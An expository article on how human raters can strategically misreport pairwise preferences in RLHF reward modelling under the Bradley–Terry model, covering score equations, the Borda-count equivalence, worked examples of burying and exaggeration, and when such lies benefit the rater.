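# Strategic misreporting of pairwise preferences under Bradley–Terry models

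## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and the strategic rater

A strategic misreport of a pairwise preference is a false answer to the question "which of these two is better?", given by someone who expects it to serve them better than the true one. The problem is old in voting and auctions, and it now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems on such answers. They usually turn the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Each person who supplies answers therefore has a small influence on how the system will behave, and may be able to increase it by lying. Research on the problem uses statistics to study how false answers change the scores, and mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that give people reason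 to be honest.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People, called raters (or labelers, annotators or workers), then compare pairs of outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any output a single numerical score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The policy is the rule the trained system uses to choose its outputs. Around the time ChatGPT appeared, the accepted recipe used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, comparisons on about 100,000 prompts for the second and another 100,000 prompts for the third. RLHF is now one part of a longer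 process, and some of the newer parts, such as training on mathematics problems with checkable answers, do not depend on a rater's taste.

The rater typically reads two responses to one prompt and marks a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce this rating to a plain A or B before training, according to the web edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This discards how strongly the rater felt about any one comparison, so an output earns a large lead in score only by winning consistently. Professional workforces produce the comparisons for the most popular models, and even small contracts can cost half a million dollars. Some applications also show ordinary users two answers and ask which they prefer. The public does not know how much of the comparison data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI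 models.

In the final step the developer does not maximise the score alone. The policy maximises

average score of its outputs − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this step. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because the scores are an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that is free to drift can end up with outputs that score well and are useless. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the solution: the best policy produces each output with probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(score / β). Suppose a prompt has just two possible outputs, equally likely under the reference model,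 and the first scores 0.41 higher. At β = 1 the trained policy produces the first output 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so 98% of the time. With a small β, then, even a slight shift in the scores can be worth a good deal to a rater who wants to move the policy.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and its likelihood

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score, s, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

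P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Since only gaps enter the formula, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Analysts therefore fix the overall level by a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero.

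To estimate the scores, an analyst asks how probable the reported comparisons would be under each possible set of scores. The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, one term for each comparison:

ℓ(s) = Σ log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of scores that maximises this sum. Developers train a reward model by minimising the same sum with its sign reversed. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In Rawat's derivation, it also maximises a Bradley–Terry likelihood, with scores computed from the policy's probabilities.

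If raters compare items A and B 100 times and A wins 60, the log-likelihood is 60 log σ(g) + 40 log σ(−g), where g is A's score minus B's. Its slope, 60 − 100σ(g), is zero when σ(g) = 0.6, so g = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The fit reproduces the observed share of wins regardless of who gave the answers or why, and the formula has no term for a rater's honesty.

Real systems face an endless supply of possible outputs, so nobody can give each one its own free score. Theoretical papers mostly assume that the score is a weighted sum of known features, s(y) = θ · φ(y), where φ(y) lists measurable properties of the output y (its length, say, or its politeness) and θ lists their unknown weights. The log-likelihood keeps its form:

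ℓ(θ) = Σ log σ(θ · [φ(winner) − φ(loser)])

Each comparison now shifts the weights, which also changes the scores of outputs that no rater saw. A real reward model has a similar structure at its top, where a linear layer turns the network's internal representation of a text into a score. But the developer normally also trains the layers underneath, so theorems that assume known, fixed features describe such a model only roughly.

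Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. It fails, for example, when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as they sometimes do. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this limitation among the model's main violations.

### When the estimate is finite

If A had won all 100 comparisons, the calculation above would have failed, because the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew and no finite gap would maximize it. In general, finite estimates exist exactly when the items cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison against the other. Ford found this condition in 1957, and Butler and Whelan (2000) restate it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. The condition also fails if raters never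 compared items in one group with items in the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) explain in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data can then settle how one group ranks against the other. The linear model similarly requires that no choice of weights gives every winner a score at least as high as that of the item it beat and some winner a strictly higher score.

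Oddly, a perfectly consistent rater is the hardest to fit. Someone who ranks A above B above C and always answers accordingly leaves A undefeated, which makes the estimates infinite, whereas occasional slips keep them finite.

The usual fix is to add a small penalty on the size of the scores, for example by subtracting half the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. In the 60–40 case, this barely changes the gap, from 0.405 to 0.397. In the 100–0 case, the gap falls from infinity to about 3.9, a predicted win rate of 98%. With a penalty one tenth as strong, that second gap would be 5.8. The analyst's choice of penalty therefore matters little when results are mixed, but largely determines the scores when results are one-sided. A hard limit on the size of θ also guarantees an estimate, and *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt,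 Maddux and colleagues, 2025) uses such a limit. Both methods particularly affect raters who exaggerate, because they tend to produce one-sided results, and the penalty or limit then determines how far the exaggeration can go.

### Pooled and separate fits

The 100 comparisons in the example could have come from one rater or from a hundred. A pooled fit puts everyone's comparisons into one likelihood and yields one set of scores. A separate fit estimates a set of scores for each rater from that rater's comparisons alone, and the developer then combines the results, for example by taking an average or a median. Ordinary reward modelling uses a pooled fit. Much of the theory on strategic raters uses separate fits, including work by Landolt and colleagues and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025).

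The two approaches disagree even when raters are honest. For example, two raters might compare A and B equally often, one with a true gap of 2 in favour of A and the other with a true gap of 1 in favour of B. Averaging their separate estimates gives a gap of 0.5 in favour of A. In the pooled data, A wins about 57% of the time, the mean of 88% and 27%, which gives a gap of only 0.30. The pooled fit averages win rates, which level off as gaps grow, so the stronger preference counts for less. Rawat therefore treats a single reward model trained on pooled labels as an implicit rule for aggregating preferences, one that can resemble the Borda count. The Borda count ranks options by their total points, with each voter giving an option one point for every other option they place below it.

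Pooling also loses information. A 60–40 split may come from 100 people who each lean slightly towards A, or from 60 who always pick A and 40 who always pick B, and the pooled gap is 0.41 in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices from differing raters do not identify the mix of preferences behind them, and that rankings of three or more outputs are needed to do so. Fitting each rater separately avoids this problem if each supplies enough comparisons, but the number needed can be large. In Landolt and colleagues' bound, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes four times as many.

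The effect of a false answer depends on whether the model is fitted to all raters' answers together or to each rater's answers separately. In a pooled fit, the false answer enters the same sum as everyone else's honest answers and directly changes the shared scores. In a separate fit, it changes only that rater's own estimate, and any effect on the policy depends on the rule that combines the estimates.

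### What counts as a strategic misreport

In their formal definition, Kleine Buening and colleagues give each rater a set of weights, θ, that represents the rater's true preferences. They define the rater's utility from a policy as the average score, under θ, of the outputs that the policy produces. A rater therefore gains nothing from a lie that changes the estimated scores but not the policy. This differs from *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024), where, according to Kleine Buening and colleagues, raters aim to influence the estimated scores.

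Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater chooses between outputs at random, with probabilities that follow from their true weights θ, so they sometimes pick the output they like less. A misreporting rater answers with the probabilities that follow from some other weights, θ′. For example, a rater whose true gap between A and B is 0.41 honestly picks A about 60% of the time, but if they answer as though the gap were 3, they pick A about 95% of the time. Besides exaggerating a preference in this way, a rater can use θ′ to reverse a preference or invent one they do not hold.

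The rater must also believe that their report will affect the fitted model. A contractor who assumes that one rater among thousands won't noticeably change the fit has no strategic reason to lie, even if a theorem shows that lying could help them.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write D for one rater's honest data, D′ for the data they would produce under some θ′, R for everyone else's reports and U for the rater's true utility. The requirement is

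E[U(policy from D and R)] ≥ E[U(policy from D′ and R)]

for every rater, every θ′ and every R, where E averages over the randomness in the rater's answers. Because the inequality has to hold for every R, a rater needs no theory about the other raters to see that honesty is safe. Some papers settle for a weaker standard, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each person does best in expectation given their beliefs and the strategies of the others.

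A method is approximately strategyproof if a rater can gain at most some stated amount, ε, by lying. Because ε is in units of the rater's utility, whether it is small depends on how much that utility differs between the rater's best and worst policies. If the difference is 0.1, an ε of 0.1 gives no protection, since no lie could gain the rater more than that.

Kleine Buening and colleagues define lying by the distribution from which a rater's answers are drawn, not label by label. A label-by-label definition would count a rater who draws an honest answer and then flips it as a liar, which they say would "blur the line between strategic manipulation and post hoc noise correction". For example, the rater who honestly picks A 60% of the time may by chance pick it only 53 times in a batch of 100, giving a fitted gap of 0.12 when the true gap is 0.41. If the rater could look over the batch and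 flip seven answers, the estimate would match the truth, and the resulting policy might well suit the rater better. A label-by-label definition would count that gain as successful manipulation, although the rater misrepresented nothing about their tastes. The definition over distributions compares the average result of answering from one's real preferences with the average result of answering from different ones, so the luck of a single batch does not affect the comparison.

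This choice loses some generality because the false answers have to look like those of some possible Bradley–Terry rater. It excludes a rater who answers honestly on most topics and by a fixed script on one, or who changes tactics partway through. Landolt and colleagues also model honest answers as Bradley–Terry draws, but they let a strategic participant answer from any distribution and adapt over time, so a guarantee in their sense covers more kinds of lie.

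Both definitions assume that the level of noise is known. Landolt and colleagues note that the formula can include a multiplier on the gap, which measures how reliably a person picks the option they prefer. They assume that the planner knows this multiplier and set it to 1. Without some such assumption, a rater who exaggerates threefold cannot be distinguished from an honest rater whose multiplier is three times as large, because their answers are statistically identical. A fixed true preference is also an idealisation. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on framing, so a changed answer need not be dishonest.

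### Influence, pay and future weight

Raters may misreport for different reasons, and a remedy that removes one reason can leave another in place. The simplest reason is that the rater wants to influence how the system behaves. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of labelers who misreport to reinforce narratives they favour. Aggregation rules such as medians address this motive by limiting how much a false report can change the policy, and they need no payments.

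In Landolt and colleagues' main example, households sell flexibility to a grid operator, for instance by running the laundry at another hour. Each household's utility is the payment it receives minus the cost of the inconvenience, and it may misstate its preferences to get a better tariff. Charges and payments can align a household's interest with everyone else's, provided that the household values the outcome in money. A contract annotator, however, may not care about the policy at all. Even with median aggregation, an annotator paid a flat fee per comparison gains by working fast, and one paid a bonus for agreeing with colleagues gains by guessing what they will say.

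A platform that collects feedback repeatedly can also penalize false reports by reducing a rater's future weight. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), by Hao and Duan, adjusts each rater's weight over time in this way, for services like the navigation app Waze that gather users' reports continuously. The penalty deters only raters who expect to return, and only if the platform eventually gets some evidence by which to judge them.

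Paid raters usually work from the buyer's detailed instructions, and Lambert lists as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. If the job is to apply the buyer's guidelines, a rater who votes by personal taste is breaking the instructions, yet the formal definitions count that rater as truthful. The definitions fit best where the developer wants to know what the raters themselves prefer. Kleine Buening and colleagues explicitly assume this by treating their raters as a representative sample of the population whose preferences the system is meant to follow.

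## How a false comparison moves the maximum-likelihood estimate

Once a developer has fixed which pairs raters compare and how often, the Bradley–Terry scores from a pooled fit depend only on how many comparisons each item wins, not on which items it beats. A rater who wants to lower an item's score can therefore vote against it in any comparison, including one against an item the rater likes even less.

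### The score equations

Write n(i, j) for the number of comparisons between items i and j, and w(i) for item i's win total, the number of reported comparisons it wins. The slope of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). If p is the model's probability that i wins a given comparison, raising s(i) slightly changes the log-likelihood at a rate of 1 − p for each comparison that i won and −p for each that it lost. These terms add up to

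∂ℓ/∂s(i) = w(i) − Σ n(i, j) σ(s(i) − s(j))

where the sum runs over all other items j. At the maximum every slope is zero, so for every item

w(i) = Σ n(i, j) σ(s(i) − s(j))

The right-hand side is i's expected number of wins under the model, so at the MLE each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. Statisticians call these the score equations because the score is the slope of the log-likelihood. Butler and Whelan credit this statement of the equations to Fienberg in 1979, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity to Ernst Zermelo, who devised the model in the 1920s to rate chess players.

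The reports affect the estimate only through each item's win total. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) illustrates what these totals leave out. Suppose a rater's truthful answers would be A over B, B over C and C over A. If the rater falsely reverses all three, each item still gets one win from them, so the estimate does not change.

A penalty of strength λ on squared scores makes an item's actual wins exceed its expected wins by λs(i). The reports still enter the equations only as win totals.

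When the score is a weighted sum of features, the totals that matter belong to features instead of items. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give the corresponding condition. In the notation used so far, it is

Σ [reported rate of A over B − fitted rate] × [φ(A) − φ(B)] = 0

with the sum taken over all the compared pairs. For length, say, the condition means that winners were longer than losers by exactly as much as the model expects. A false answer shifts this total for every feature on which the two outputs differ, and so affects the scores of outputs that nobody compared.

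Under these equations, a single false answer has the most effect when it contradicts the consensus. If the current fit gives A a 79% chance of beating C, one more answer in favour of A puts A's wins 0.21 above expectation. An answer in favour of C puts them 0.79 below, a pull almost four times as strong. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that when a pair is newly compared, an item's score rises if its result is better than the model predicted and falls if it is worse.

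### Why the fit ranks items by Borda count

Suppose raters compare every pair n times. Add n/2 to both sides of the score equation, as if each item had also tied with itself. The equation becomes

w(i) + n/2 = n f(s(i)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − s(j))

and the sum now runs over all the items, including i. The function f is the same for every item, and it increases with t. An item with a higher win total must therefore have a higher score. Ranking items by their win totals is exactly what the Borda count does, so the fitted ranking is the Borda ranking.

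Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought this result to human feedback in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit to data with hidden context orders the alternatives by Borda count, with or without the penalty on squared scores. Halpern and colleagues credit the closest earlier statement of the result to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues on voting and tournaments.

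They also checked the result on artificial data. The alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's value was always its own number. From 0.8 upwards, its value was twice its number in half of the simulated judgments and zero in the other half, so the average was still its number. The fitted scores nevertheless followed the Borda count and ranked the alternatives from 0.8 upwards below those just under 0.8. An alternative valued at zero in half of the judgments loses about half of its comparisons, however high its value is in the other half.

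The paper concludes from the Borda result that annotators have an incentive to misreport, since it is well known in voting theory that participants in a Borda count may gain by misstating their preferences. Its contribution was to show that reward modelling has the same problem. It does not construct a specific false report or look for annotators who made one.

Most work building on the result concerns honest disagreement. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that direct preference optimization also ranks outputs by Borda count, relative to the reference policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, start from the same equivalence and bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best average utility. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the equivalence to motivate a method that gives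 groups influence in proportion to their size. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) addresses strategic behavior, adding that contributors who understand the rule can shape the outcome through which comparisons they provide as well as through their labels.

The second lever exists because an output's Borda count depends on its opponents. Halpern and colleagues define an output's Borda score as its chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent, and their proof covers any distribution from which the developer draws the two outputs independently. A different distribution can produce a different ranking. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three outputs and two equally common types of user who disagree sharply about the first two. When the third output makes up 2% of the draws, the second ranks above the first. At 4% the order reverses, even with unlimited data and unchanged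 preferences.

The equivalence holds exactly only when each output has its own free score. Halpern and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues found that when scores are weighted sums of features, the fit can rank one output above another even though every rater prefers the second. The shared weights have to explain all the comparisons at once, so comparisons that weigh more in the fit may override a unanimous preference on one pair. For a real reward model, then, the Borda count describes how the fit tends to rank outputs, but not its exact ranking.

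### A worked example

Take three outputs, A, B and C, and suppose that raters compare all three pairs equally often. They choose A over B in 55% of comparisons, A over C in 80% and B over C in 75%. Measured per comparison of each pair, the win totals are

- A: 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35
- B: 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20
- C: 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45

Solving the score equations puts A 0.22 above B, and B 1.13 above C.

Now suppose that a quarter of the raters favour B and always report C over A. If they answered honestly, they would choose A over C 80% of the time, like everyone else. The pooled rate for A over C falls by a quarter of 0.80, from 0.80 to 0.60. A's win total drops to 1.15 and C's rises to 0.65, while B's stays at 1.20. B now has the most wins, so it must have the highest score. The new MLE puts B 0.07 above A and 0.77 above C.

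| Comparison | Honest reports | Fit to honest reports | Reports with the lie | Fit with the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| A over C | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Nobody changed an answer about A and B, and A still wins 55% of their direct comparisons. The fit nevertheless ranks B first.

Fewer than a quarter of the raters need to lie to reverse the order of A and B. A began 0.15 ahead of B, and each percentage point of raters who lie reduces A's lead by 0.008, so the order flips once about 19% of them do. The threshold falls if the comparison set contains near-copies of C, because each copy gives the same raters another chance to vote against A. It is 12.5% with two copies and 7.5% with ten. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common in language-model data, since a model asked the same thing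 repeatedly tends to return the same answer in different words. They also report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting is sensitive to such copies even when raters are honest.

The effect of a lie also depends on how the developer prepares the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the split among raters with the majority's choice before fitting the model. In the example, the majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C both before and after the lie, so the lie would have no effect. The majority would favor C over A only if more than 37.5% of raters told the same lie. Using the majority's choice requires several raters to judge the same pair, and it discards the difference between a 55% majority and a 95% one.

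### How far the scores move

For small changes in the reports, the score equations yield a simple formula. If the scores change slightly, by Δs, expected wins change by I Δs, where I is a matrix called the information matrix. Its off-diagonal entry for items i and j is −n(i, j) p(1 − p), where p is the fitted rate of i over j, and each diagonal entry makes its row sum to zero. Expected wins have to match the new win totals, so

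Δs ≈ I⁺ Δw

where Δw is the change in the win totals and I⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of I. The matrix has no ordinary inverse, because the overall level of the scores is arbitrary. The pseudo-inverse picks the solution in which the changes in score sum to zero.

In the example, Δw is −0.20 for A, 0 for B and +0.20 for C. The formula predicts that A's lead over B shrinks by 0.32 and B's lead over C by 0.43. The true changes are 0.29 and 0.36. The approximation gives the correct directions, including the reversal of A and B, but overestimates both changes because it is accurate only for small changes in the data, and here a quarter of the raters lie.

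An item with few comparisons has small entries in I and therefore large ones in I⁺, so its score is easy to move. Suppose raters have compared a new output with just one other, ten times, and each output won five. Flipping one answer makes the result 6–4 and moves the gap between their scores by ln(6/4), or 0.41. If raters had compared the two 1,000 times and the wins were evenly split, flipping one answer would move the gap by only 0.004. A rater who supplies many of the comparisons on a rare topic may therefore have much more influence there than their share of the whole dataset suggests.

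The same applies to groups of items with few comparisons between them. Suppose two large groups have thousands of comparisons inside each, but are linked only by ten comparisons between one member of the first and one member of the second. Adding up the score equations across the first group cancels all its internal comparisons, because each is a win for one member and a loss for another. The remaining condition involves only the ten linking comparisons, so the thousands of honest comparisons inside the groups do not limit how far a false one can shift the groups relative to each other. If the ten were split 5–5, flipping one moves every item in the first group by 0.41 relative to every item in the second and leaves the gaps inside each group unchanged.

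Bong and Rinaldo measure this kind of weakness with the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, since the smallest is always zero. Its reciprocal is the largest factor by which I⁺ can magnify a change in win totals, so a low eigenvalue means that some combination of the items' scores is easy to shift. They prove that if this eigenvalue is at least 2 ln d, where d is the number of items, the probability that no finite estimate exists is at most 2/√d. A few false answers can therefore move the estimate furthest when the data barely determine the scores.

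A false answer also moves the estimate more when the pair is one-sided, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. It is 0.25 at 50–50 and about 0.01 at 99–1. Flipping one answer in 100 moves the estimated score gap by 0.04 if the result was 50–50, but by 0.70 if a 99–1 result becomes 98–2. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows how the effect spreads to other pairs. If A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that A beats B 67% of the time. If the first rate falls to 98%, the implied rate drops to 50%. A few false answers about a near-certain comparison can therefore decide a close one, provided that raters rarely compare the close pair directly.

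For models with features, Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a matching formula for the effect of giving slightly more weight to one rater's answers about one pair. The weights θ change in proportion to

[rater's rate − fitted rate] × H⁻¹ [φ(A) − φ(B)]

where H is the information matrix for the features. The first factor measures how much the rater departs from the consensus. The second is large when the two outputs differ on features that seldom vary among the compared pairs. A rater who wants influence would look for questions on which both factors are large. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) studies a related kind of sensitivity, asking whether removing a small fraction of the comparisons, such as 1%, can reorder the fitted scores.

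### Kinds of lie

The lie in the worked example, placing a strong rival below an item the rater actually likes less, is known in voting as burying. Changing an answer from A to B in a direct comparison would be more efficient, because it moves a win from A to B and so closes the gap in their win totals by two, while burying closes it by one. But raters who already choose B over A every time have no such answers left to change, and they can still reduce A's wins by choosing C over A.

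Raters can also lie by overstating their certainty. Suppose the same quarter of raters honestly choose B over C 75% of the time and now report B every time. B's win total rises by a quarter of 0.25, or 0.06, to 1.26, still short of A's 1.35. Exaggeration achieves less than burying here because it can only add wins that B would have missed under honest answers, and a clear preference leaves few of those. It can add many more when the preference is close. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their model of RLHF, a rater always gains by exaggerating a preference, though whether lies benefit raters in general depends on how the developer turns scores into a policy.

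In a model with features, a rater can also lower the weight on one feature by claiming an interest in another that they do not care about. This works because the fit estimates all the weights together. Suppose that longer outputs tend to be more polite, with a correlation of 0.5 between the differences in length and politeness across the compared pairs, weighted as in H. Suppose also that both features vary equally. A rater who wants politeness to count for less finds pairs that are equally polite and always chooses the longer output. These answers raise the total for length and leave the total for politeness unchanged. To a first approximation, each unit they add to the weight on length takes half a unit off the weight on politeness, because length now accounts for some of the wins that politeness accounted for before.

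### The trace in the fitted rates

In the worked example, the lie creates a detectable mismatch between the model and the data. The fitted rate for A over B is 0.48, but raters chose A in 55% of those comparisons. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. Hamilton and colleagues list this product rule among the model's defining properties. The honest data nearly satisfy it, with a product of 3.67 and odds of A over C of 4. The lie leaves the product unchanged but lowers the odds of A over C to 1.5.

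Reports exceed the fit by 0.067 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the errors form a cycle. With three items and equal numbers of comparisons, they always do, because the score equations make each item's errors cancel. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) generalises the idea by splitting a set of comparisons into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder.

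A developer can test for such errors. In the example, a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level would detect the misfit about four times in five with roughly 130 comparisons per pair. Detecting the slight misfit in the honest data equally often would take about 16,000 comparisons per pair. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) gives a formal test of whether a dataset follows the model. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) gives tests aimed at cycles, which extend to sparse data in which raters compare only a small share of the possible pairs. If a prompt has only two outputs, however, there is no third item to complete a cycle, so any misfit can show up only through features shared with other prompts.

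The greater difficulty is identifying the cause of misfit. When Singh and Davidov applied their tests to real data, they found substantial cycles that earlier analyses had missed, with no suggestion that anyone had lied. Differences in taste alone can produce misfit. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a population of raters who each follow a different one. Honest raters can also produce majority cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that, under general preferences, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of raters grows.

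An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how large the error can be when every rater answers truthfully. Sixty per cent of raters value output X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values Z at 2. X therefore beats Y 60% of the time, X beats Z 60% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time. The win totals are 1.2 for X and 1.3 for Y, and the fit ranks Y first. The fitted probability that X beats Y is 0.46, compared with the observed rate of 0.60. This error is twice as large as the error from the lie about A and C.

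Honest raters could produce exactly the same pooled rates as the population with the liars, so no test on those rates can distinguish the two. Suppose that 30% of raters rank the outputs A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, A, C, 15% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. If they all answer truthfully and without slips, A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time.

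A good fit also doesn't show that raters were honest. In the example's honest data, A beats C slightly more often than the product rule implies. If just under 2% of raters told the same lie, the pooled rates would satisfy the rule exactly. Examining each rater's answers separately doesn't show whether they were honest either. Someone who always reports B over C, C over A and B over A has given a consistent ranking, and an honest rater with those preferences would give the same answers.

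## When a false report benefits the rater

A lie that changes the scores helps a rater only if it makes the system behave more as that rater prefers. Whether it does depends on how the developer turns scores into behaviour. One system might always use the output with the highest score, while another picks at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked. The group that buried output A in the earlier example gains from its lie under some of these rules and loses under others.

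### The same lie under different deployment rules

In that example, when all raters report honestly, A scores 0.22 above B, and B scores 1.13 above C. When a quarter of the raters always report C over A, B scores 0.07 above A and 0.77 above C. Suppose each of these raters gets a utility of 2 from B, 1 from A and 0 from C. If the system always uses the highest-scoring output, their false reports change the output from A to B and raise each one's utility from 1 to 2.

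Suppose the developer trains a policy with the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, and the reference model gives all three outputs equal probability. The policy samples outputs in proportion to exp(score / β). At β = 1, the lie raises B's probability from 38.9% to 41.7%, but it raises C's more, from 12.6% to 19.4%. A becomes less likely, and the group's utility falls from 1.26 to 1.22. At β = 0.1, C almost never appears with or without the lie, so the lie mainly shifts probability from A to B, and the group's utility rises from 1.10 to 1.67. The lie leaves the group's utility unchanged at a β of about 0.63.

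A system might also have to choose between two options. Suppose it is given each of the three pairs equally often and picks each option with the probability that the fitted model assigns to it. The lie then lowers the group's utility from 1.25 to 1.18.

The table also includes the milder lie from the earlier example, in which the group reports B over C every time instead of 75% of the time.

| How the system uses the scores | Honest reports | Burying A below C | Exaggerating B over C |
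|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top output | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Sampling at β = 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Sampling at β = 1 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Sampled choices between pairs | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.29 |

Burying benefits the rater when small differences in score strongly affect which output the system uses. Exaggeration makes no difference when the system always uses the top output, because A scores highest either way, but it benefits the rater under all three sampling rules.

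Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a classical test for whether a rater can ever benefit from a false report. The test considers every outcome that one rater could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's stay fixed. The method is strategyproof exactly when the truthful report always yields the rater's favourite of these outcomes. If the group is treated as a single rater with a quarter of the weight, it can bring about either A or B under the top-output rule. Its truthful report yields A even though it prefers B, so the method is not strategyproof.

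### Why reversing a preference fails when answers are sampled

The last row of the table follows from the score equations, which make each item's expected wins equal its reported wins. So if the system is given each pair as often as the raters were and samples its choices from the fitted model, it will on average choose each output as often as the raters did. The group's average utility is then the sum of each output's utility times its win total, divided by the number of pairs. For honest reports, that is (1 × 1.35 + 2 × 1.20) / 3 = 1.25.

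A false answer can only move a win from one output to another. Moving a win from A to C hurts the group, because its members prefer A to C. The system's answers to "A or B?" do improve, raising the group's utility on that question from 1.44 to 1.52, but the losses on the other two questions are larger.

Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this reasoning to scores that are weighted sums of features. Write α for the difference between the features of the two options in a query, and p for the probability that the system picks the first option. They define the system's impact vector as

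ψ = average of (p − ½) α

over the queries the system will meet. A rater with true weights θ gets θ · ψ more utility than they would if the system flipped a coin each time. For example, if ψ is 0.2 for length and −0.1 for politeness, a rater who cares only about length, with weight 1, gains 0.2 over the coin, and one who cares only about politeness loses 0.1. Two systems with the same impact vector are equally good for every such rater, even if they answer individual queries differently.

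The pooled fit makes the total of p × α the same for the fitted rates as for the reported ones, so we can replace the fitted rates in ψ with the reported ones. In expected utility, the fitted system is equivalent to a lottery that, for each query, draws one of the raters who labelled it and answers as that rater would.

Under the lottery, a rater who always names the same option on a given query affects their own utility through a single term, equal to their share of the labels on that query times plus or minus half their utility gap. The term is positive if they name the option they prefer, and it doesn't depend on other raters' answers or on their own answers to other queries. Honesty is therefore best on every query, whatever the other raters do. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof as raters' choices become deterministic. If each rater's share is the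 same on every query, the result is a random dictatorship.

This is consistent with the finding of Siththaranjan and colleagues that a Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. Their result concerns the ranking of outputs, which decides the outcome when the system always uses the top output. When the system samples its answers instead, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, and this cancels the advantage that burying gives in the ranking.

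An honest Bradley–Terry rater whose utility gap on a query is g picks the better option only with probability σ(g). Before multiplying by the rater's share of the labels, honest answers contribute g(σ(g) − ½) to their utility, and picking the better option every time would contribute g/2. The difference, g σ(−g), is the limit of what the rater can gain by exaggerating. It is 0.16 at a gap of 0.41, peaks at 0.28 when the gap is about 1.28, and falls to 0.14 at a gap of 3. The gain is small at narrow gaps because the rater has little at stake, and it shrinks at wide gaps because the rater already picks the better option almost every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a stronger exaggeration always beats a weaker one, so no report is the best possible. They also bound the distance between the noisy system and the strategyproof limit. The bound shrinks exponentially as each rater's narrowest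 gap widens, so near-ties can keep it loose.

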